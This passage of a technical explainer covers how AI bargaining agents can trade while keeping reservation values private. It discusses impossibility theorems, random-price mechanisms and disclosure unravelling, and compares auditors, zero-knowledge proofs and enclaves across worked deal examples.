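- Neither side, knowing its own limit, expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else contributes money.

The theorem covers every possible procedure because of the revelation principle. For any form of bargaining in which each side plays its best reply, a trusted broker could ask both sides for their limits in confidence, work out what each would have done, and announce the same result. Lying to the broker would have the same effect as acting differently in the original negotiation, so neither side could gain by it. To prove that no procedure works, we therefore only need to prove that no such broker can get honest reports and arrange every worthwhile trade.

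The obstacle is the subsidy needed to give both sides a reason to report their limits honestly. A broker could charge the buyer the seller's reported floor and pay the seller the buyer's reported limit. Neither side's report would then affect its own price, so both would report honestly. But if the buyer's limit is 80 and the seller's floor is 60, the buyer pays 60 and the seller receives 80, so someone has to contribute the other 20. If both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the subsidy averages 16.7 points per negotiation, which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough.

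In this case, no procedure without a subsidy achieves a higher average gain than Chatterjee and Samuelson's linear equilibrium. The formulas imply that 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the deals with the least to gain, so the two sides lose only 16% of the total value. Anyone who claims that a protocol lets agents find every worthwhile deal while hiding their limits should explain which of the theorem's conditions it avoids.

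A marketplace that charges for its services can prevent even more trades. In the same example, the rule that earns a broker the most allows a trade only when the buyer's limit is at least 50 points above the seller's. A marketplace that hosts the enclave and also sets the trading rules therefore has a financial reason to block many deals that both sides want.

There are several ways around the theorem, but each needs special circumstances. If everyone knows that the seller's floor is at most 60 and the buyer's limit is at least 70, a fixed price of 65 always works. A fixed price can also work if only a few values are possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3, where a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade.

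Two companies that trade every week could also agree on a procedure before they know their limits for each deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, who found procedures that produce every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, as long as neither party can withdraw from a round that its own limit makes unattractive. Both companies could be better off over a year.

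In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia question the assumption that the parties care only about average gains. They show that efficient trade is possible if the parties are risk-averse enough, or if the value they place on the good depends strongly enough on their wealth. They consider the required degrees of risk aversion realistic. The result may apply to a family selling its house, but is less likely to help a large firm buying office chairs.

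### A price drawn at random

The parties can get honest answers without a subsidy if they give up influence over the price. A computer draws a price at random from 0 to 100, and they trade if both accept it. A buyer with a limit of 80 cannot gain by lying, because refusing a price of 70 could forgo a gain of 10 and accepting a price of 90 could bring a loss of 10.

When the price is set in advance, honesty is each agent's best choice whatever the other side does, so neither has to guess how clever its opponent is. Hagerty and Rogerson's *Robust Trading Mechanisms* (1987) showed that prices set in advance, fixed or random, are essentially the only rules with this property. Čopič and Ponsatí's *Optimal robust bilateral trade* (2016) extended the proof to cases that had previously needed technical restrictions. The economist Vincent Crawford found that if people think only a few steps ahead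 and nobody can observe how many, only random prices make honesty everyone's best choice.

The drawback is that many good deals fail. With limits of 80 and 60, the two sides trade only if the price falls between them, which happens 20% of the time. This table compares the rules when both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100:

| Rule | Average gain | Negotiations that end in a deal | Chance of a deal at 80 and 60 |
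|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade (impossible without a subsidy) | 16.7 | 50% | 100% |
| Sealed bids at the linear equilibrium | 14.1 | 28% | 0% |
| Fixed price of 50 | 12.5 | 25% | 0% |
| Random price from 0 to 100 | 8.3 | 17% | 20% |

A narrower range of prices helps if the parties know roughly what the good is worth. If a price guide puts it between 55 and 85, a random price in that range succeeds two times in three for this pair. *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) also describes a procedure that, on average, beats every price set in advance. The buyer may pay more than the seller receives, and any difference goes to a third party.

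If the buyer's agent expected another draw after a failure, it would refuse a price of 78 and wait for a lower one, and honesty would no longer be its best strategy. The program therefore has to rule out a second draw, and both sides have to accept that a deal worth 20 points will usually fail.

Two sides that only accept or refuse a set price reveal little about their reservation values. If both accept a price of 70, the seller learns that the buyer's limit is at least 70, and the buyer learns that the seller's floor is at most 70. Both should send their answers to an auditor or an enclave that announces only whether there is a deal, so that a side that refused the price learns nothing about the other's answer.

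Procedures that give both sides the same average gains can differ greatly in how much they disclose. Čopič and Ponsatí describe a procedure that matches the rule's average gains, in which both sides report their limits and trade at the midpoint with a probability equal to the gap between the limits. If the limits are 80 and 60, they trade at 70 with a probability of 20%. Honest reporting is again the best strategy, because a seller who exaggerates its floor makes a deal less likely. But if they trade, each side can calculate the other's exact limit from the price and its own limit.

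### When refusing a proof gives the answer away

When proofs are easy to produce, the seller can also draw conclusions from a refusal to provide one. Schlegel and Sun trace this idea to work by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981, which showed that even people with unfavorable information may have to disclose it, a process economists call unravelling.

It requires a fact that someone can verify. A budget that a company's board has approved may be one, but a true reservation value isn't. Suppose approved budgets are equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100, and the price ends up halfway between the seller's floor of 60 and the seller's estimate of the budget. A low budget then gets the buyer a low price.

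1. If nobody proves anything, the seller estimates 80, the average. Every buyer with a budget below 80 gains by proving it.
2. The seller now assumes that a buyer who stays silent has a budget between 80 and 100, and estimates 90. Buyers with budgets between 80 and 90 therefore provide proof as well.
3. The estimate for silent buyers rises to 95, then to 97.5, and so on. In the end, only buyers with a budget of 100 have nothing to gain from a proof.

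A zero-knowledge proof doesn't stop the seller from inferring the buyer's budget. A buyer with a budget of 80 could prove that its budget is at most 85 without revealing the exact figure. But the seller would assume that the budget is 85, because a buyer with a lower budget would have proved a lower limit. To avoid overpaying, the buyer has to lower the proven limit to 80, which reveals its budget.

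Unravelling stops early if a proof is expensive. If a proof costs the equivalent of 6 points, buyers with budgets above 76 stay silent in equilibrium, so the seller estimates a silent buyer's budget at 88 and the price is 74. The buyer, whose budget is 80, could lower the price to 70 by proving it, but would save only 4 points, less than the proof costs. If the cost falls to 1 point, only buyers with budgets above 96 stay silent, and this buyer is better off disclosing. Faster and cheaper proofs can therefore reduce a buyer's privacy.

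It also stops if some buyers have no proof to give. If half the buyers never got a formal approval, those with budgets above about 83 can withhold their proof and pass as buyers who have none. This protection disappears once a marketplace issues signed budget certificates to every buyer.

A seller sometimes can't infer much from a buyer's refusal to disclose its budget. Showing a large budget would reassure a seller who doubts that the buyer can pay, but it would also lead to a higher price. The buyer might therefore be refusing because it has too little money or because it has plenty.

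Evidence that is easy to replace doesn't start the process. If the board can approve 65 today and 80 tomorrow, the seller should ignore a proof of today's figure and has no reason to hold its absence against the buyer.

Finally, the marketplace can forbid such proofs. The ban must cover voluntary proofs as well as those sellers request, because the buyers with the lowest budgets would offer theirs unasked and everyone else would have to do the same. The agents' protocol should carry only the agreed certificates and offers, with no way to attach a budget proof.

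Deleting the buyer's budget after the talks doesn't protect the buyer in the current deal, because the seller's agent would use it to set the price before the enclave deleted it. Deletion does protect the buyer in later negotiations, which makes disclosure less risky and may lead to more of it. Schlegel and Sun suggest that disclosure followed by deletion could change what people choose to disclose, since the usual theory assumes that nobody can take back what they have revealed.

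The same pressure is useful for constraints such as keeping personal data out of the price. If a seller refuses to prove that it ignored the buyer's postcode, the buyer may suspect that it used it. If the proof is easy to produce, honest sellers will provide it without having to reveal their reservation values, and the others will stand out.

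## Which trust assumptions can be afforded, and how the methods combine

No method can hide what the offers and the final price reveal about the buyer's limit. The methods differ in whom the two sides must trust, who sees the limit and how much they cost.

| Method | What the parties have to trust | Who sees the reservation value | Claim it supports | Would anyone notice a breach? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
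| Neutral auditor | The auditor's honesty, discretion and skill | The auditor | The policy obeys the rule on nearly all inputs like those in the tests, and past offers obeyed it | Rarely, if the auditor leaks; sometimes, if it skips tests | Thousands of dollars per agent |
| Proofs on offers | Standard cryptography, the software and whoever signs the limit | Nobody outside the buyer's side | This offer obeys the rule; with a committed acceptance rule, also that the decision came from it | No, but forging a proof means breaking standard cryptography | Less than a cent per deal |
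| Proofs of model inference | Standard cryptography, the software and whoever tested the model | Anyone who checks the proof, if the limit is in the prompt | This message came from the committed model | No, for the same reason | Cents to about a dollar per deal |
| Enclave | The chip manufacturer, the machine's host and the program | Nobody, unless someone breaks in | These messages came from the committed program, and a built-in price cap holds on all inputs | Rarely on a private machine, more often in a guarded data center | Less than a cent per deal on top of running the model |

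Nobody appears to have published a price for auditing a bargaining agent, so the auditor's cost is an estimate of $8,000, based on a week of work at $200 an hour. The other costs follow from the timings in earlier sections.

The buyer and the seller face different risks. An auditor who leaks the buyer's limit hurts the buyer and may benefit the seller. A forged proof hurts the seller, who relies on an offer that breaks the rule, but it doesn't reveal the buyer's limit. A broken enclave can hurt both, because an attacker can read the secrets and fake compliance.

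### A purchase for a few hundred dollars

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $400 for a used laptop, and its owner would accept $300. If they would otherwise agree on $350, a leak of the buyer's limit costs the buyer at most $50, so an $8,000 audit isn't worth paying for. Proofs on offers suit this deal best, because they run on the buyer's own device, cost almost nothing and reveal the limit to nobody. An enclave would be nearly as cheap, but both sides would have to trust a chip manufacturer and a host for little benefit, since their agents have no confidential documents to discuss.

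The seller may not need a proof. In one test scenario for Wang's software kit, a customer's agent negotiates a grocery order with the store's agent within fixed spending limits. The customer personally reviews the first large order. Both sides sign the result, and once an escrow contract holds the payment, the store has little reason to ask whether the agent exceeded its authority.

The choice changes if the seller is a retailer. The customer may then want to know that the price doesn't depend on personal data and that the rival buyers exist. These claims are hard to prove with a formula. But a retailer uses the same agent for thousands of sales, so an $8,000 audit spread over 10,000 sales costs 80 cents per sale. Each customer can then use an attestation report to check that the agent is the one the auditor tested.

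### A supply contract worth millions

A manufacturer would pay up to $8 million for a year's supply of parts, and the supplier would accept $6 million. If the supplier learned the manufacturer's limit, it could raise the price from $7 million to almost $8 million. They must also agree on delivery dates, quality guarantees and penalties for delay, and their agents may want to show each other production schedules.

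An enclave in a neutral data center fits this deal best, because the agents can discuss all of this openly while the program caps the price. Auditing each agent beforehand is also worth the money, at about 0.1% of the contract's value. The auditor can use invented limits, so it never learns of the $8 million.

The formula from Stephenson and colleagues roughly estimates whether the secret is safe. With one cloud company, a 0.5% chance of detection and their estimated penalty of $7.5 billion, stealing is unprofitable if the secrets are worth up to about $38 million in total. One $1 million secret is far below that limit, but 40 of them on the same machines would exceed it.

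A technician has less to lose than the company. If getting caught would cost a technician $2 million in lost income and fines, the chance of detection would have to be at least one in three to deter the theft of a $1 million secret. The technician would also have to find a buyer, which makes detection more likely.

If the parts are a standard product and only the price is being negotiated, zero-knowledge proofs on the offers are enough, and neither company has to trust any hardware. If the companies mainly worry about bad faith, a human auditor who reads the logs afterwards is more useful. If the government of the country hosting the data center owns the supplier, the manufacturer can keep its limit out of the enclave and check the price on its own machine.

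### A patent license whose secret lasts for years

A company asks for a royalty of 5% of sales on its patent but would accept 2%. It expects to license the patent for eight years to ten more firms, each with annual sales of $50 million. If a leak of the 2% figure lowered these royalties by one percentage point, the company would lose $40 million. That is slightly more than the $38 million that a single cloud company could protect under the assumptions above.

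Enclaves have another problem when the limit must stay secret for years. Someone could record an encrypted message today and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. IPTF, an Ethereum group that publishes privacy designs for financial institutions, warns of this risk for the encrypted data that enclave operators store. The message that carries the limit into the enclave faces the same risk unless the parties use encryption that resists quantum computers. A manufacturer whose limit expires when it signs a contract can ignore this risk.

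Proofs on offers fit the patent license best, because commitments like those in the worked example hide the minimum even from someone with a quantum computer. The company keeps the minimum on its own machine, and a language model negotiates the other terms without access to it.

The same method can back up some of the company's factual claims. Suppose its agent writes, "None of our other licensees pays less than 3%." The company can prove this about the signed licenses it has committed to, without revealing their terms. It can't prove that no other license exists, so an auditor who reads its accounts would have to confirm that the list is complete.

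The choice changes if the license includes unpublished know-how that the other side has to see before it can name a price. The company's agent could then explain the know-how inside an enclave while the minimum royalty stays outside it. If the know-how is too valuable to trust to an enclave, an ordinary confidentiality agreement and gradual disclosure may be safer.

### Secret tests for a secret agent

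Combining two methods gives the most protection when both check the same statement, because one can then catch the other's errors. If they check different steps, an error in either can invalidate the result.

An ordinary audit exposes the agent to the auditor. It may also expose the tests to the agent's developer, who could then train the agent to pass them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, avoid both problems by running the audit in an enclave:

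1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the test data.
2. The auditor sends both to the enclave in encrypted form, and the developer sends the model in the same way.
3. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither the model nor the test program can tamper with anything else.
4. The enclave publishes one overall result, with an attestation report that contains fingerprints of the model and the tests.
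5. When someone uses the model later, another enclave confirms that it is the same model and signs each reply.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves and used it to test a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on three standard benchmarks, with 500 prompts for each. The model ran at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12.

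At these rates, 3,000 test negotiations of 3,000 tokens each would take one enclave machine 57 days and cost about $520, compared with half a day and $11 on the GPU. Most of the difference comes from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave by itself only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a GPU to reduce the total overhead to as little as five times.

With this design, the developer no longer has to trust the auditor with the model, but both have to trust the hardware manufacturer, which here is Amazon. An attacker who breaks the enclave gets the model and the tests and can forge the result, and the auditor wouldn't notice because it sees only the result. The enclave also can't check whether the tests are any good, but the report contains their fingerprint, so the auditor can publish them later and let others judge them.

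Because the developer never sees the test program, a dishonest auditor could write one that encodes the bargaining agent's acceptance threshold of 76 in the last digits of the score. The developer should therefore load an invented threshold, and the enclave should report only whether the agent passed.

### A certified number behind the proof

An auditor can also certify the limit that a proof refers to. For the supply contract, it could read the board's approval for $8 million and sign the commitment to that number. It wouldn't need to see the agent, but it would learn the number that the manufacturer most wants to hide.

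The auditor can detect a failure of the proof, but checking the proof won't reveal a failure by the auditor. If someone forged a proof for an offer of $8.5 million, the auditor could compare the offer with the limit it had certified. But if the auditor mistakenly signed a commitment to $10 million, an offer of $9 million would pass the proof check. Having the manufacturer sign the commitment too would guard against such a mistake, but not against collusion between the manufacturer and the auditor.

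In *A Smart-Contract to Resolve Multiple Equilibrium in an Intermediated Repo Trade* (Aronoff and Townsend, 2026), clients vouch for the numbers instead. In the repo market, investors borrow cash for a short time against US Treasury bonds. The lender and the borrower each have their own broker-dealer, and the two dealers trade with each other. Each dealer gives a program a list, signed by the dealer and its client, of the interest rates the client would accept for different amounts. The program picks the amount with the highest joint profit, which the dealers split equally.

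A signature is weak evidence if the signer can gain by lying. Suppose the lender would accept 4% and the borrower would pay 5%, and the two dealers split the difference, earning half a percentage point each. If the lender and its dealer both sign 4.6% instead of 4%, each dealer earns only 0.2 points, but the lender gets an extra 0.6 and can share it with its dealer. Together they gain 0.3 points, and the other dealer loses 0.3. Aronoff and Townsend rule this out by assuming that clients and dealers make no side deals. An auditor with no stake in the trade would be a more credible signer than the client.

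### An enclave that has to prove its result

An enclave can also generate a zero-knowledge proof of its own result. IPTF describes how a bank in Frankfurt could sell bonds to a bank in Singapore this way. Both banks encrypt their orders and send them to an enclave, which matches the orders and proves that it followed the rules. The assets change hands only if the proof passes a check on a blockchain. If the enclave crashes first, both banks can reclaim their assets after 24 hours.

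Someone who breaks into this enclave can read the orders but can't falsify the trade, because the check on the blockchain doesn't depend on the hardware. The banks therefore have to trust the enclave only to keep their secrets. According to IPTF, the design runs about 10% to 50% slower than the same program without protection.

Aronoff and Townsend describe two versions of their design. One pairs an enclave with a proof, as IPTF's does. In the other, according to the appendix, the dealers' own computers or a few independent servers use multiparty computation, so no single machine sees both lists of rates, and a blockchain checks the proof. According to the main text, however, an enclave does the computation in both versions.

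The clients' lists stay secret, but the dealers' own limits do not. The program shows one dealer the smallest profit margin the other would accept, and the first dealer can then agree to it or ask for a higher one. This reveals a reservation value even if the hardware and the cryptography work perfectly.

Adding a proof helps less when agents haggle. The proof could show that the final price is within both limits, but an attacker who controlled the enclave could set the price at 79 instead of 70 and the proof would still be valid. The proof prevents this only if a formula determines the price, as in the repo design.

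The agents in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* combine range proofs with enclaves on their users' own devices. If the buyer broke into its own enclave, a proof tied to a certified limit would still keep the buyer's offers within that limit, but the seller could no longer be sure that the certified program had chosen them.

*zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025) also combines an enclave with a proof, but the proof doesn't protect against a broken enclave. In its example, a tenant and a landlord write their rental agreement as a program, sign it and lock a deposit on a blockchain. At the end of the lease, the enclave reads the inspection report and calculates each side's share of the deposit. A zero-knowledge proof then releases the money.

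The proof shows that the agreement is on the blockchain's register, but the steps Liu and Green list don't check the calculation. If a broken enclave awarded the whole deposit to the landlord, the proof would still be valid. The steps also don't check that the share came from the enclave, so a landlord who knew the agreement and the secret number in its commitment could apparently claim any share. The simplest repair is to check the enclave's signature. A proof of the calculation itself would also protect against a broken enclave.

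### What is in use as of October 2026

No published account appears to describe a real deal in which an AI agent proved that it followed agreed rules while hiding its reservation value. The methods that have been used in practice, blind bidding for insurance claims and the Danish sugar beet auction, handled numbers that people had chosen.

Enclaves are the closest to commercial use, since cloud companies already rent them out. In June 2026, OPAQUE (2026), which sells protected computing for AI, launched a platform that gives customers and auditors a signed receipt for each action an agent takes. In August, it announced TRACE, an open format for recording what software an agent ran, which policies applied and which tools it used. OPAQUE developed TRACE with hardware companies and contributed it to the Linux Foundation. Both the platform and TRACE are general-purpose, and these descriptions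 come from OPAQUE's press releases.

Several other parts exist as prototypes. Schnabl and colleagues ran real audits in an enclave, though not of bargaining agents. Solberg's Sable proves the output of a large model but does not hide the prompt. The device-native agents combine most of the parts needed for a private negotiation, but their developers tested them only in controlled scenarios. Liu and Green generated their proof in 2.2 seconds on a laptop, but they measured only the proofs and assumed a perfect enclave.

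The repo design and, for the most part, the enclave in which agents can speak openly are blueprints. Bottazzi and Park tried the enclave idea in a prototype app that compared two people's private profiles and revealed them only if the two were a good match. They stopped using the app as a test because the profiles differed too much to score consistently. They think the main obstacle to using such enclaves is that models respond inconsistently to a valid attestation.
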